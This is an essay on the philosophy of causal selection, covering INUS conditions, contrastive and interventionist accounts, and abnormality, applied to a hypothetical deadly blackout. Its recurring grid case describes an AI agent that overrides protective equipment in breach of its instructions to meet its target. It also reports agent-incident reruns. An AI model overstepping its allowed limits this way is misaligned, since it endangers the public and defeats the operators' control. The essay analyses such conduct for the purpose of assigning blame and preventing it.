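# Causal selection and naming the cause of an AI catastrophe

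## Causes, background conditions and the last step before a disaster

Causal selection is the practice of calling one or a few of the things that contributed to an event its cause and treating the others as background. In the usual example, someone drops a lit match in a wood and the wood burns. The fire needed the match, the dry leaves and the oxygen that is always in the air, but almost everyone who hears the story says that the match caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) quotes the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, who say that lawyers, historians and ordinary people would all refuse to name oxygen as the cause of a fire, and would keep the word for something like a short-circuit, a dropped cigarette or lightning.

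People make the same choice after disasters, and with artificial intelligence they are already arguing about it before one has happened. If an AI system contributes to the deaths of many people, some will blame the system's own conduct. Others will blame criminals who used it, the competition between companies that hurried it to market, or the managers who approved its release. All of these may have contributed, just as the match and the leaves both did. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a study of how lay people assign causes, describes a dense web of contributing factors from which society, and eventually the courts, must pick out particular contributions. A court has to decide which contributions to look for before it can consider whether they have been proved.

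A factor is causally relevant to an outcome if, with other things suitably fixed, the outcome would not have happened, or would have been less likely, without it. Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* uses a rough version of this idea, in which the outcome depends on the factor when other factors are controlled for. If a match sets leaves on fire, both the match and the leaves are causally relevant to the fire, but people select the match as the cause. A background condition is a causally relevant factor that they don't select, such as the leaves. There is an old dispute about whether any principle guides this selection. John Stuart Mill and David Lewis refused to rank causes at all, while much recent psychology links the choice to what is abnormal in the situation.

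Woodward prefers the leaves to the oxygen as his example of a background condition because of a 1991 experiment by Cheng and Novick. They found that people do not judge a factor to be a cause at all if it is always present, rather than merely normal. Oxygen is nearly always present on Earth, so people may rule it out before they begin selecting among causes. The phrase "the cause" can also mislead, because people often select several causes together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, four movers carry a piano upstairs, and it is natural to count each mover's effort as a cause and the staircase as a condition.

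Causal claims also differ in whether they concern one event or a kind of event. Philosophers call the first singular or token claims and the second general or type claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives an example of each: "The drought caused the famine" is about a particular drought and famine, whereas "drowsy driving causes crashes" is about drowsy driving in general. According to Woodward, causal selection is most conspicuous in singular claims, and he leaves open how far it extends to general ones. Arguments about AI easily move from one kind of claim to the other, but good evidence that misaligned systems cause disasters may be very poor evidence that misalignment caused a particular disaster.

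### Mackie's short-circuit

In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie showed how to write down a set of relevant factors and the position of each one in it. He began with experts who investigate a house fire and conclude that an electrical short-circuit caused it. They cannot mean that the short-circuit was necessary for the fire, because they know that an overturned oil stove could also have started one. They also cannot mean that it was sufficient, because the house would not have caught fire if nothing flammable had been nearby, or if an efficient automatic sprinkler had been in the right spot.

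Mackie takes them to mean that a group of conditions together guaranteed the fire, including the short-circuit, the inflammable material, the absence of a sprinkler and no doubt much else. The rest of the group would not have produced the fire without the short-circuit, and no other group of conditions that would have guaranteed a fire was present in the house that day.

Mackie called the short-circuit an INUS condition, and the initials spell out its position:

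- **Insufficient**: by itself the short-circuit does not burn the house down.
- **Necessary**, or more accurately **non-redundant**: the inflammable material and the missing sprinkler would not have burned it down without the short-circuit.
- **Unnecessary**: this describes the group as a whole, since houses also burn when an arsonist arrives with petrol.
- **Sufficient**: this too describes the group, since once all of it is in place the house burns.

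Mackie used the word "necessary" in the phrase he abbreviated as INUS, but he pointed out that the part it describes might be replaceable, since some other source of sparks could have completed the same set of conditions. "Non-redundant", a term he took from the philosopher Michael Scriven, requires only that the remaining conditions would not have been enough by themselves.

The formal version is short. Let P be the result and A the factor under discussion. Let X stand for the other members of A's group, and Y for all the other groups that would also produce P. Then A is an INUS condition of P if and only if, for some X and some Y,

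(A and X) or Y

is necessary and sufficient for P, while A alone is not sufficient and X alone is not sufficient. The definition rests on an assumption that Mackie stated openly, namely that P has some necessary and sufficient condition, however complicated.

If the formula has no Y, (A and X) is the only way to get the result, and A is necessary for it. If there is no X, A is sufficient by itself. If both are missing, A is necessary and sufficient. Mackie used the phrase "at least an INUS condition" to cover these cases along with the standard one. The phrase is useful because investigators often have evidence that a factor belongs to some sufficient group of conditions but no evidence about whether other such groups exist.

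A statement such as "the short-circuit caused the fire" then carries, as a rule, four claims:

1. The short-circuit is at least an INUS condition of the fire.
2. The short-circuit happened.
3. The rest of its group was in place as well.
4. No group that lacks the short-circuit was complete on that occasion.

Mackie thought that refuting one of these claims usually refutes the causal statement, though he did not think the claims capture the full meaning of "cause". He also stressed how little the speaker needs to know. An investigator can be sure that the short-circuit belonged to some group of conditions sufficient for the fire without being able to list the rest of the group or the other ways the house might have burned, just as one can be sure that someone is at the door without knowing who it is.

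### The causal field

No list of conditions is ever literally complete. The fire, for example, also required that no nuclear explosion destroy the Earth just after the short-circuit. Mackie handled this with the causal field, an idea he took from the philosopher John Anderson. The field is the setting that people take for granted when they ask a causal question, and its features are not candidates for the cause. A full causal statement has the form "A caused P in relation to the field F", although speakers seldom state F. The formula above has to hold only within that field.

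One of Mackie's examples is a man with skin cancer. If his doctor asks why he developed it now and not earlier, the field is the man's own life, and the answer may be a dose of radiation. The doctor might instead ask why he fell ill when other men with the same exposure did not. The man's body and medical history are the same, but the field is now men who received the radiation. Since all of them received it, it doesn't distinguish those who fell ill from those who didn't, and the answer may be some constitutional factor that nobody has yet identified.

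Mackie held that the choice to place a feature in the field or among the conditions is generally arbitrary, but that the same feature cannot be treated in both ways at once. The experts can treat the presence of inflammable material in the house as a condition of the fire. If they instead include it in what they mean by "this house", they can no longer cite it as a condition.

Mackie's analysis does not single out one cause of an event, even when the field is settled. In his paper, most of which is reprinted in Sosa and Tooley's *Causation* (1993), he grants that people tend to call a factor "the cause" if it appears in every group of conditions sufficient for the effect. They say that the yellow fever virus is *the* cause of yellow fever because nobody gets the disease without it, although immunity can stop the virus from producing it. They say only that sweets cause tooth decay, which has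 other sources. For a particular event, however, each member of the complete group can equally be regarded as the cause. Members may be labelled "predisposing" or "triggering", but Mackie called it "quite arbitrary" to pick out some as main and others as secondary when all are equally non-redundant.

The INUS analysis is known to count some things as causes when they are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) gives the standard counterexample, which Mackie discussed in a later book. Factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock, and a moment later workers in London go home. The hooters, the absence of anything that would set them off at another hour, and whatever else sends Londoners home at five together guarantee that the London workers leave. The hooters therefore pass the INUS test, although they have no effect in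 London. Mackie concluded that a cause must also have causal priority over its effect, which means, roughly, that preventing the cause would be a way of preventing the effect. The hooters fail this condition because silencing them would not keep anyone in London at work. Mackie did not believe that he had fully analysed causal priority, and philosophers have continued to repair the theory.

Mackie's account can mistake a side effect of a shared cause for a cause. For example, a company in a hurry may both skip a safety test and advertise an earlier launch date. The early date will then correlate with the accident, and a careless investigator could record it as a contributing cause. With a check for this error, the core of Mackie's idea has worked well enough for legal theorists to adopt a close relative, the NESS test, which asks whether something was a necessary element of a sufficient set.

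### The grid case

In a hypothetical case, an electricity company lets an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, balance its grid. One winter night the agent overrides protective equipment to meet its target, although its instructions forbid this. A city loses power for days and people die. Because a competitor was about to release a rival product, the agent's developer had skipped its usual pre-release test, which would have caught this behaviour. The grid also had no independent cut-off that could have taken control away from the agent.

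| Letter | What it stands for | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| M | The agent pursues its target by forbidden means | Yes |
| H | A hurried release skips the test that would have caught this | Yes |
| N | The grid has no independent cut-off | Yes |
| U | Criminals use AI to attack the grid | No |
| R | A rival's release is coming, which leads to H | Yes |
| E | The deadly blackout | Yes |

In this invented world the blackout has exactly two routes:

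E occurs if and only if (M and H and N) or (U and N).

M is an INUS condition of E. It is insufficient because the test would have stopped such an agent and a cut-off would have disconnected it. It is non-redundant because a hurried release and a missing cut-off do no damage while the agent behaves. The group containing M is sufficient but unnecessary, since a criminal attack could also have blacked out the city. The same reasoning applies to H. If the developer had run the test, it would have kept the agent off the grid, and M and N would not have caused the blackout. All four of Mackie's claims hold for both M and H, since the rest of their group was in place and the attack did not happen.

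N differs in one respect. It appears in both groups, so the formula can be rewritten as

N and ((M and H) or U),

which makes it plain that there is no blackout without N. Within this model N is necessary, in the way that the virus is necessary for yellow fever. (Real grids also fail in ice storms, and a larger model would have routes that a cut-off does not close.) It remains an INUS condition all the same, because Mackie's definition allows an INUS condition to be necessary. It is not sufficient, and the grid had presumably run for years without a cut-off and without a disaster.

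Another objection some philosophers would raise to N is that it is an absence. David Armstrong held that only positive factors drive events, not omissions. Mackie's analysis allows for absences, such as the missing sprinkler. Hart and Honoré made absences less mysterious by arguing that "he did not pull the signal" describes what the man did by contrast with what he might have done. Similarly, N describes the actual grid, where the agent's commands went straight to the equipment, by contrast with a grid where something stood in between.

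U shows the difference between general and particular causal claims. It could cause a blackout on this grid, so a security adviser who had warned of it beforehand would have been right. But U did not occur, so it did not cause this blackout.

R, the rival's coming release, does not appear in the formula because it worked through H. Suppose that R, the developer's fear of losing customers and a manager's freedom to waive the test were together enough to bring about H. If these conditions replace H in the formula, R becomes a non-redundant member of a longer group sufficient for E. So R is also an INUS condition of the blackout, one link further back. Mackie accepted causes of this kind. In one of his examples, two men commit a crime on behalf of a criminal organisation. He remarked that one might call the organisation's existence a deeper cause without contradicting the claim that the two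 men's actions caused the crime.

The choice of field changes which conditions are candidates for the cause. If investigators take it for granted that grids have no independent cut-offs, N moves into the field and the formula shrinks to (M and H) or U. They can then no longer name the missing cut-off as the cause, although it mattered as much as before. If they instead take it for granted that agents sometimes break their instructions, the formula becomes N and (H or U), and the agent's conduct is no longer a candidate.

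### Near and distant causes

A proximate cause is close to the harm in the chain of events, and a distal cause is further back. In law, "proximate cause" more narrowly means a cause close enough to the harm to carry liability, so calling something proximate in court partly settles who is liable. Here both terms refer only to position in the chain.

In accidents with AI agents, the last step before the harm is usually something the agent did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the factors behind an incident into system factors, contextual factors such as the tools available to the agent, and the agent's own cognitive errors. The errors are closest to the incident, but they result from the system and its context. In the grid case, the rival's plans come first, then the skipped test, and the forbidden override is the last step.

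N is harder to place. It is the most distant factor if we date it from the electricity company's decision to do without a cut-off, perhaps ten years earlier. If we date it from the moment when a cut-off would have acted, it is about as close to the blackout as the override. Absences can often be dated in both ways, which is one reason to be wary of arguments that rest on distance.

M and H belong to the same sufficient group, and the group needs both of them, even though weeks passed between the skipped test and the override. If a factor's importance is the number of routes to the disaster that removing it would close, N is the most important factor in this model, because removing it closes both routes, while removing M or H closes only one. Someone who wants to know whom to punish will want a different measure of importance, but a factor's distance from the disaster doesn't provide either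 measure.

Some experimental evidence points the same way. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a system that rebuilds and reruns incidents involving AI agents. The system counts an element of the environment as a cause only if changing that element alone lowers the harm. In the reruns, whether an incident repeated depended mostly on its environment and task, and much less on which model drove the agent, even though the model's decision was the last step before the harm. In one set, five models caused harm in 85% to 98% of sessions. Adding a neutral note to the setting left the range at 83% to 98%, and restating the broken rule in the user's own message lowered it only to 67% to 80%.

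The percentages come from the reruns that each model repeated most, and selecting those reruns by itself makes the models look alike. A comparison between five models can also reveal only what differs between them. A tendency that all five share is a background condition of the comparison, as the radiation was among the exposed men, so it cannot show up as a cause however much it contributes. The study names one such tendency, the agents' taking the most direct path they knew, as a second cause. The experiment therefore gives good reason to look for causes before the last step, but no reason to exclude the agent's conduct from the causes.

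### What the usual labels name

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or uses methods that its developers and users did not want. In the grid case, the term refers to M. Misalignment does not require malice or even a wrong goal. The agent pursued the target that the electricity company had set, but it used a method that nobody wanted.

Misuse means that people use an AI system to do harm on purpose, so calling a disaster misuse names U as its cause. Researchers who classify incidents sometimes define misuse more broadly. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, includes any use outside the system's intended purpose, even if the system worked as designed and someone used it to cause harm. The electricity company did not misuse its agent under either definition, because it used a grid-balancing agent to balance a grid. The study's coding rules class harm from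 a system's errors or design as harm within the intended purpose.

A structural cause is a feature of the setting, such as competition or weak regulation, that pushes many actors towards risky choices. The term applies to R, or more precisely to the competition that led to the rival's release. N may also have a structural cause, if no rule required grid companies to install a cut-off and it was cheaper not to. Structural causes are easy to confuse with systemic harm, which *Whose Risks Count?* defines as harm that arises in labour markets, institutions or other wide systems. Systemic harm is classified by where the harm arises, so a blackout that harms people in a single hospital can have a structural cause without being a systemic harm.

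H fits none of these labels well. It stands for a decision by people at the developer to ship the agent without the test. N may have resulted from a similar decision, if an engineer at the electricity company once proposed a cut-off and a manager turned it down.

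## The view that the choice of cause depends on the question asked

On Mackie's analysis, the agent's forbidden override, the hurried release and the missing cut-off were all among the conditions that were together sufficient for the blackout, and there is no more reason to call one of them the cause than another. Philosophers who accept this still have to explain why people keep singling one out. A common explanation is that each choice answers a particular question, which the speaker often leaves unstated.

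### Every condition on a par

Mill gave the classic argument for treating the conditions equally in *A System of Logic* (1843). When someone eats a dish and dies of it, people say the dish caused the death, but others may eat the same dish and live. Death reliably follows only from a combination that includes the dish, the person's constitution, their health that day and perhaps even the state of the atmosphere. Mill concluded that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, including negative ones, meaning the absence of anything that would have stopped the effect. People usually call just one of these conditions the cause, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Mill's complaint that they do so in a "capricious manner". In the grid case, Mill's real cause is M, H and N together, plus any background conditions assumed in the model.

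In *Causation* (1973), Lewis also put the conditions on an equal footing, but he called each of them a cause, whereas Mill reserved the word for the whole set. Roughly, Lewis held that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, or if a chain of such dependences links them. The match and the oxygen both pass this test. Lewis admitted that people single out the abnormal causes, or those under human control, or those they think good or bad, or just those they want to talk about. He offered no theory of these "principles of invidious discrimination" because he wanted to know what makes something one of the causes in the first place.

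On this view, which the philosophers Bebb and Beebee call egalitarian in *Causal selection and egalitarianism* (2024), every event has an enormous number of causes. In their example, the causes of sending an email include the sender's click on "send", the electricity reaching the laptop, the oxygen in the room, the Big Bang and the absence of a hungry lion. An egalitarian can agree that some of these causes are nearer, more deliberate or more surprising than others, but denies that such differences make any of them more of a cause.

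The best argument for egalitarianism is that it separates what happened from how people judge it. Bebb and Beebee point out that a court may need to establish which harms followed from a defendant's negligence before it asks whether the defendant is culpable. Anyone who judges actions by their consequences also needs a way to identify those consequences without already judging the actions. In the blackout case, an investigator who has already decided that the developer is to blame may never check whether a cut-off would have worked.

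There is also some evidence that ordinary people accept the equality when they can express it. Bebb and Beebee describe an unpublished study by Wesley Buckwalter in which a computer deleted some emails because two people had logged on, one of them against the rules. Participants could say that this happened because the rule-breaker logged on, because the other person did, or because both did, and over 90% chose "both". Most experiments don't offer that option, and participants in them tend to favour the rule-breaker.

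Hart and Honoré resisted the egalitarian view. They argued that selection is "not arbitrary or haphazard", since lawyers, historians and ordinary people mostly agree about which factor to name. They also held that the contrast between causes and mere conditions is part of what causal words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, if this is so, it is doubtful that anyone has the neutral concept Lewis set out to analyse, or that intuitions about examples could be evidence for it.

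The second ground is weaker. Woodward observes that nobody could ask how people select among the relevant factors without some prior notion of relevance. He also points out that whether poison killed a particular person does not depend on how often people swallow poison, even though frequency influences selection. But the first ground stands, because if every condition is on a par, the agreement between speakers needs an explanation, and "caprice" doesn't provide one.

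### Why this rather than that

Many why-questions have an unstated alternative. Someone who asks a friend why she was late usually wants to know why she was late rather than on time, not why she came late rather than not at all. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, calls the thing that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. He argues that a cause has to mark a difference between them, with nothing corresponding to it in the history of the foil. In his example, the plants in front of his house are doing badly while those at the back thrive. The soil can't explain the contrast if it is the same in both places, but the steady light that only the plants at the back receive can, even though there is nothing abnormal about light.

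Lipton adds that a cause must make the effect significantly more likely. This condition excludes cases such as a driver who speeds for a while, slows down, and later collides with a lorry at a crossroads. The collision depended on the speeding, because otherwise the driver would have reached the crossroads a few minutes later. But arriving then would have been just as risky, and we don't call the earlier speeding a cause. Similarly, if a software fault had delayed the grid agent's first day at work, the delay would not count as a cause of the blackout merely because the blackout would not have happened on exactly that night without it.

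Hart and Honoré's best-known example of how the choice of cause varies with the speaker is a famine in India. A peasant may say the drought caused it. The World Food authority may say the Indian government caused it by failing to build up reserves, and treat the drought as a mere condition. Hart and Honoré thought the speakers differ about what is normal. The peasant takes the government's policy for granted, while the authority compares India with other countries and finds the policy unusual.

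Lipton agrees with them about the example but rejects their explanation of it. In his view, the drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in years without a drought, and the lack of reserves explains why it came in India rather than in countries that had reserves. Both explanations would still hold if droughts and empty granaries were common. If the rains failed in most years, the drought would still distinguish a year of famine from a good one. The peasant and the authority need not disagree, because they are answering different questions.

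The method carries over to the grid case once we describe suitable foils:

- **Why did this agent black out a city, rather than another?** Suppose that a second developer released its agent in the same hurry, onto a grid that also had no cut-off, and the agent kept to its instructions. The two cases share H and N, so the answer is M.
- **Why did the blackout come this year, rather than after testing?** Suppose that the developer's earlier agents had the same tendency when they were first built, and that the test caught it each time before release. The tendency does not distinguish this year from the others, and neither does the lack of a cut-off, so the answer is H.
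- **Why did this city go dark, rather than the one across the border?** Suppose that the same agent, just as untested, broke the same instruction there and a cut-off took control away from it. Now the answer is N.

These comparisons put Mackie's causal field to work. When an investigator picks a foil, everything that the two cases share goes into the field.

A foil does not always reduce the candidates to one. Suppose the developer asks why the city went dark rather than having an ordinary winter night, and on an ordinary night a tested agent follows its instructions. Then M and H both differ between the two nights. To separate them, the developer has to compare the blackout with a night on which only one of them was present.

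The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer uses contrasts to reconcile Mill's observation that causal selection is capricious with Hart and Honoré's observation that it is predictable. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, selection looks capricious to a listener who doesn't know which alternatives the speaker has in mind, and becomes predictable once the listener knows them. The account doesn't rank the conditions themselves.

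### Naming what one can change

People also ask about causes because they want to do something about them. In *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), the British philosopher R. G. Collingwood imagined a car that skids on a bend, hits the kerb and turns over. For the driver, the cause is that he took the corner too fast. For the county surveyor, who maintains the roads, it is a defect in the road's surface or slope. For the manufacturer, it is a design that put the car's centre of gravity too high. Each names a condition that he could have changed, and each learns a different lesson from the accident. Collingwood's general rule was that, for any given person, the cause in this practical sense is the condition that person can produce or prevent. He accepted that a mere spectator, who can do neither, has no such cause to name.

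The rule explains only some of people's choices of cause. The peasant in the famine example names the drought, although he can't make it rain, and people name lightning as the cause of a forest fire without supposing that anyone could have stopped it. Lipton regards Hart and Honoré's account as an advance on older views that identified causes with whatever people can manipulate or control. So an interest in explaining the difference between two cases is not always a practical interest in disguise, although the two often lead to the same answer. The World Food authority's answer serves both interests, because the missing reserves distinguish India from other countries and a government can build reserves.

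In the grid case, Collingwood's rule gives clear answers for two of the people involved. An engineer who trains agents for the developer can try to change how the next agent treats a forbidden shortcut, so for her the cause is M. The grid operator at the electricity company can't retrain another company's software, but he can have an independent cut-off installed, so for him the cause is N.

A legislator, by contrast, can change several of the conditions. She could require developers to test agents before release, which acts on H, or require grid companies to install cut-offs, which acts on N. She could also try to weaken the pressure from the rival's release, which acts on R. Since she can act on more than one condition, she needs some way to rank them.

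Collingwood's three people are also unusually willing to draw lessons for themselves. After a real blackout, the developer would have a motive to name the missing cut-off as the cause, and the electricity company would have a motive to name the agent. Each would be naming something the other could have changed. This does not make either claim false, but it is a reason to ask who would have to act if people accepted that claim.

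### The best point to intervene

Several philosophers and psychologists have developed Collingwood's idea into a general account, on which to select a cause is to mark it as the best place to intervene. Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe proposed a version in 2009. Hitchcock later wrote, in a passage that Bebb and Beebee quote, that a central function of identifying causes is to find interventions that work alongside others that are "feasible, expected, and desirable". Woodward attributes another version to Morris and colleagues, which concerns how effective future interventions would be.

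Woodward illustrates the idea with a fire that needs both a lit match and dry leaves. Suppose someone will face a similar situation in future but doesn't know which factors will be present. If they wanted a fire, it would make sense to bring a match, since dry leaves will probably be there anyway and lit matches are rare. People accordingly select the match as the cause. If the goal were to prevent a fire, removing either factor would work, so this goal gives no reason to prefer the leaves. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg argue that the match is therefore the better choice, because intervening on it is better for one goal and no worse for the other.

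When either of two factors would be enough by itself to cause an outcome, the same reasoning favours selecting the more common one. In Woodward's example, a patient dies with two diseases, each fatal by itself, one widespread and the other rare. Anyone who wants to prevent future deaths should start with the widespread disease, and in experiments with this structure people tend to select the more common cause.

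The usual version of the account is based only on how often each factor occurs, or whether it breaks a norm. Woodward points out that, taken literally, the "best intervention" should also depend on how hard the intervention is. Lightning is rare, which ought to make it a good target, but nobody can do much about it. A lit match is both rare and easy to produce. He knows of no test of whether ease of intervention separately affects which cause people select, and suggests running one.

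Some invented numbers show how much this matters in the grid case. Suppose that the grid has no cut-off, and that in any year there is a 20% chance that the developer's agent would break its instructions, a 30% chance that the developer skips the test and a 2% chance of a criminal attack. If the three are independent, M and H occur together with a chance of 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. The yearly chance of a blackout is then

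1 − (0.94 × 0.98) ≈ 7.9%.

Suppose the engineer, the operator and the legislator can each take one measure. The engineer can retrain the agent, but this only halves the chance that it breaks its instructions.

| Who acts | Measure | Factor | Yearly chance of a blackout afterwards | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Retrain the agent | M | 4.9% | 10 million |
| Grid operator | Install a cut-off | N | 0% | 60 million |
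| Legislator | Require the test | H | 2.0% | 5 million |

The version based on frequency favours M because it is the rarest of the three conditions, and somebody who wanted to complete the set would do best to supply the rarest one. But the engineer's measure reduces the risk least, and the cut-off reduces it most. For each million spent, the compulsory test lowers the risk about nine times as much as the cut-off, so a legislator with a small budget would start with the test. The order would change again with different figures.

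The match example also relies on a tie-break that fits disasters poorly. The match is selected as the cause because it is the better choice for somebody who wants a fire, while the two factors are equal for somebody who wants to prevent one. Nobody at the inquiry wants a blackout, so this tie-break doesn't apply. If perfect measures against M and against H were both available, each would leave the same 2% risk from criminals, and the frequency of M and H would give no reason to prefer one over the other. The choice would have to depend on cost and ease of change.

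The account also has a difficulty with time. Investigators ask what caused a blackout that no intervention can now prevent, but the account ties the answer to what would work on other occasions. Woodward acknowledges this tension and does not resolve it. In practice, what contributed to a past blackout can differ from what people could now change to prevent another. If the electricity company has installed a cut-off since the blackout, nobody can now intervene by adding one, but this does not change how much the lack of one contributed to the blackout.

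When people don't choose the best target, Woodward responds partly by criticising them. If they select causes in order to find good interventions, they can do it badly. For example, a coroner will usually record the infection that killed a malnourished patient, although feeding people better might prevent more deaths than fighting each infection separately. The account can then be good advice about which cause to select, even where it is a poor description of what people do.

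### From interests to arbitrariness

The choice of cause can depend on interests without being arbitrary, and some answers can still be better than others. Similarly, which railway station is nearest depends on where you are standing, but someone who directs you to a different one has still made a mistake.

Bebb and Beebee give a causal example with the same structure. Twenty milligrams of a poison are enough to kill, and an assassin gives her victim twenty-five. At her trial, the court says that the dose caused the death. The assassin thinks that the dose made no difference, since a little less would also have killed him. Some philosophers, including Schaffer, take causal claims to have two unstated contrasts, one for the cause and one for the effect. Giving the victim twenty-five milligrams rather than none caused him to die rather than survive, but giving him twenty-five rather than twenty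 did not. The court and the assassin can accept both claims, whose truth depends on the poison and the victim's body.

In the grid case, too, people's interests have only a limited effect on the answer. A criminal attack was not a cause of this blackout, whatever anyone's interests, because there was no attack. A politician who wants to talk about cybercrime can sensibly ask why the grid was open to attack, but that is a different question from why the city went dark that night. Likewise, an interest in testing can't make the skipped test a cause if the test would have missed the behaviour. Engineers with access to the test and the agent would have to determine that. If they find that it would have, H drops out of the formula, whatever question is being asked.

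Some disputes that appear to be about values or emphasis are therefore about facts. It is worth checking whether two opponents agree on what would have happened without each factor before either accuses the other of choosing a convenient cause.

### The gardener and the Queen

Omissions are a harder case. In an example from Bebb and Beebee, Jon goes on holiday after his neighbour Jack promises to water his houseplant on Wednesday. Jack forgets and watches television that evening. The Queen, who has never heard of Jon or his plant, is also watching television that day. The plant dies, but it would have lived if either Jack or the Queen had watered it. In Woodward's retelling, Jack is the gardener responsible for the plants. In both versions, people call Jack's failure a cause of the death and deny that the Queen's was.

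Bebb and Beebee worry about what follows if both judgements are true. The plant's survival depended on each omission in the same way, so an egalitarian ought to count both as causes. If only Jack's was a cause, the ordinary concept of causation is not egalitarian. They also raise a deeper problem for the many philosophers who think of causation as a natural relation, one that holds whatever people's interests and rules may be. Suppose the Queen had made the promise and Jack had not. Both could have watched television exactly as before, but people would now say that the Queen's failure killed the plant. If they were right, changing who made the promise would have changed what caused the plant's death without changing anything either of them did that day.

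Contrasts don't solve this problem, as Bebb and Beebee note in discussing contrastive theories. The obvious alternative to not watering the plant is watering it, for both Jack and the Queen.

The best-intervention account does better at first sight. Woodward says that the best intervention is to change the gardener's behaviour, and there are practical reasons to agree. Jack lives nearby and knows about the plant, whereas the Queen would have had to learn about it and travel to Manchester. But suppose that a second neighbour had a key, knew about the plant and had promised nothing. She could have watered it as easily as Jack, yet I think most people would still name Jack as the cause, so the promise matters as well as convenience.

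An egalitarian can keep the Queen's omission among the causes by saying either that people's judgements in these cases are mistaken because of some bias, or that people are avoiding a remark that would be true but misleading. If a driver who needs petrol asks for the nearest station and you direct him to one you know is closed, you have told him the truth and misled him. Similarly, it might be true but misleading to say that the Queen's failure killed the plant, since a listener would infer that she had some duty towards it. Bebb and Beebee examine the experiments that bear on both defences and conclude that the experiments don't yet settle whether the ordinary concept of causation is egalitarian.

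Woodward thinks the worry rests on the mistaken assumption that there is a single concept of causation, which either includes norms or excludes them. People ask many different causal questions about the same situation, such as what total effect one factor has on another, what effect it has along a particular route, or which of several relevant factors to select as the cause. Norms can influence the answer to the last question without influencing the answers to the others. This dependence on interests does not trouble him, because once someone has specified the goal or the question, whether an answer is correct is often an objective matter.

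His reply preserves the natural relation that Bebb and Beebee were worried about. The plant would have lived if either Jack or the Queen had watered it, and this is a fact about the plant. The question "Who failed to water the plant after promising to?" also has a correct answer, but the question already includes the promise. The reply makes the answer objective by putting the norm into the question, so it doesn't help people who disagree about the norm.

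The missing cut-off on the grid is an omission of this contested kind. The electricity company did not install one, the maker of the protective equipment did not include one, and the regulator did not require one. A retired electrician in another country also did not install one, but nobody will name him as the cause. The dispute between the company, the equipment maker and the regulator is about what each of them owed to the city, and evidence about the wiring will not resolve it.

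### When people dispute the question

Suppose the developer and the electricity company agree on the formula for the blackout and on every fact in the case. The developer asks why the city went dark when the one across the border did not, and answers that the city had no cut-off. The electricity company asks why this agent broke its instructions when the rival developer's agent did not, and answers that this agent was misaligned. Both answers are correct, and they are compatible. The two companies disagree about which question the inquiry should ask, so more evidence about the blackout will not settle their dispute.

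The two sides can still give reasons for preferring one question to another. One reason is that a question may rest on a false assumption. If the city across the border had never used the agent, its quiet night is no evidence that a cut-off would have worked, and the developer needs other evidence. The two sides may also share a purpose. If both want to prevent another blackout, they can compare the questions by how much the answers would help, and much of that comparison is factual, as with the risks and costs in the table. Woodward expects selection to be systematic only where the goal behind it is widely shared. That condition is not met when a company chooses a question because the answer would cost it little.

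Sometimes the people asking for the cause have different purposes. The families of the dead may want compensation, while the legislator wants a rule for the next agent. Facts about the grid don't determine which of these matters more, so the families and the legislator would have to argue about it like any other conflict of aims. But an inquiry with a duty to both can answer their questions separately, and it may then name two causes without contradicting itself.

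## The view that the cause is whatever departs from the normal

People who hear about a forest fire name the match as its cause without first agreeing on a purpose or a foil. Hart and Honoré explained this by a shared sense of how things usually go. On their view, the cause is whatever departed from the usual.

### A departure from the usual course

Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, collects the passages in which Hart and Honoré set out the idea. They held that people pick out a cause by its "departure from the normal, ordinary, or reasonably expected course of events". Oxygen in the air belongs to that course and a short-circuit does not. (They also gave voluntary human acts a special place, whether or not the acts are unusual.)

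What is normal varies from place to place. Hart and Honoré imagined a fire in a laboratory that takes special precautions to keep oxygen out, where one might well say that oxygen caused the fire. What is normal also varies with the person asking, and Hart and Honoré used this to explain why the peasant and the World Food authority name different causes of the famine.

Hart and Honoré added that normality is often an "artefact of human habit, custom, or convention", which helped them treat omissions as causes. Drivers normally switch on their lights after dark, so a driver's failure to do so can be the cause of a collision. By the same reasoning, the missing cut-off in the grid case is a cause of the blackout if grids normally have one, and a mere condition if they don't.

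Lipton, who rejected their explanation of the famine example, objects more generally that many causes are normal. Old people often die of pneumonia, but pneumonia can still be the cause of a particular old man's death. The sun caused this rock to warm, even though it warms every rock. More recent theories based on abnormality capture many ordinary judgements, but *Normal Causes for Normal Effects* (2017) argues that they systematically get others wrong. So abnormality can't be a requirement on every cause, though people may still lean towards the abnormal factor when they choose among several that contributed.

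Hart and Honoré had little evidence even for that claim beyond their own sense of how English is used, and legal critics suspected that they were describing how lawyers talk. Psychologists have since tested the claim in experiments.

### Two people take pens

In 2008 Knobe and Fraser told participants about a philosophy department whose receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them. Professors are supposed to buy their own, but they usually take the pens too, despite repeated emails from the receptionist. One day an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message, and there are no pens left.

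Participants rated how far each person had caused the problem, from −3 ("not at all") to +3 ("fully"). The professor's average was 2.2 and the assistant's was −1.2. Everyone rated both people, according to a footnote by Knobe and Fraser that Summers quotes, and the footnote's statistics imply that there were only about 18 participants.

*Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2018) reports that Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment in 2010 with a weaker result. On a scale from 1 to 7, the professor scored 4.05 and the assistant 2.51. The gap was still statistically significant, but 4 is the middle of the scale, so on average participants hardly agreed that the professor had caused the problem. When a second version of the story allowed professors to take pens, the professor's score fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although the assistant had done the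 same thing in both versions.

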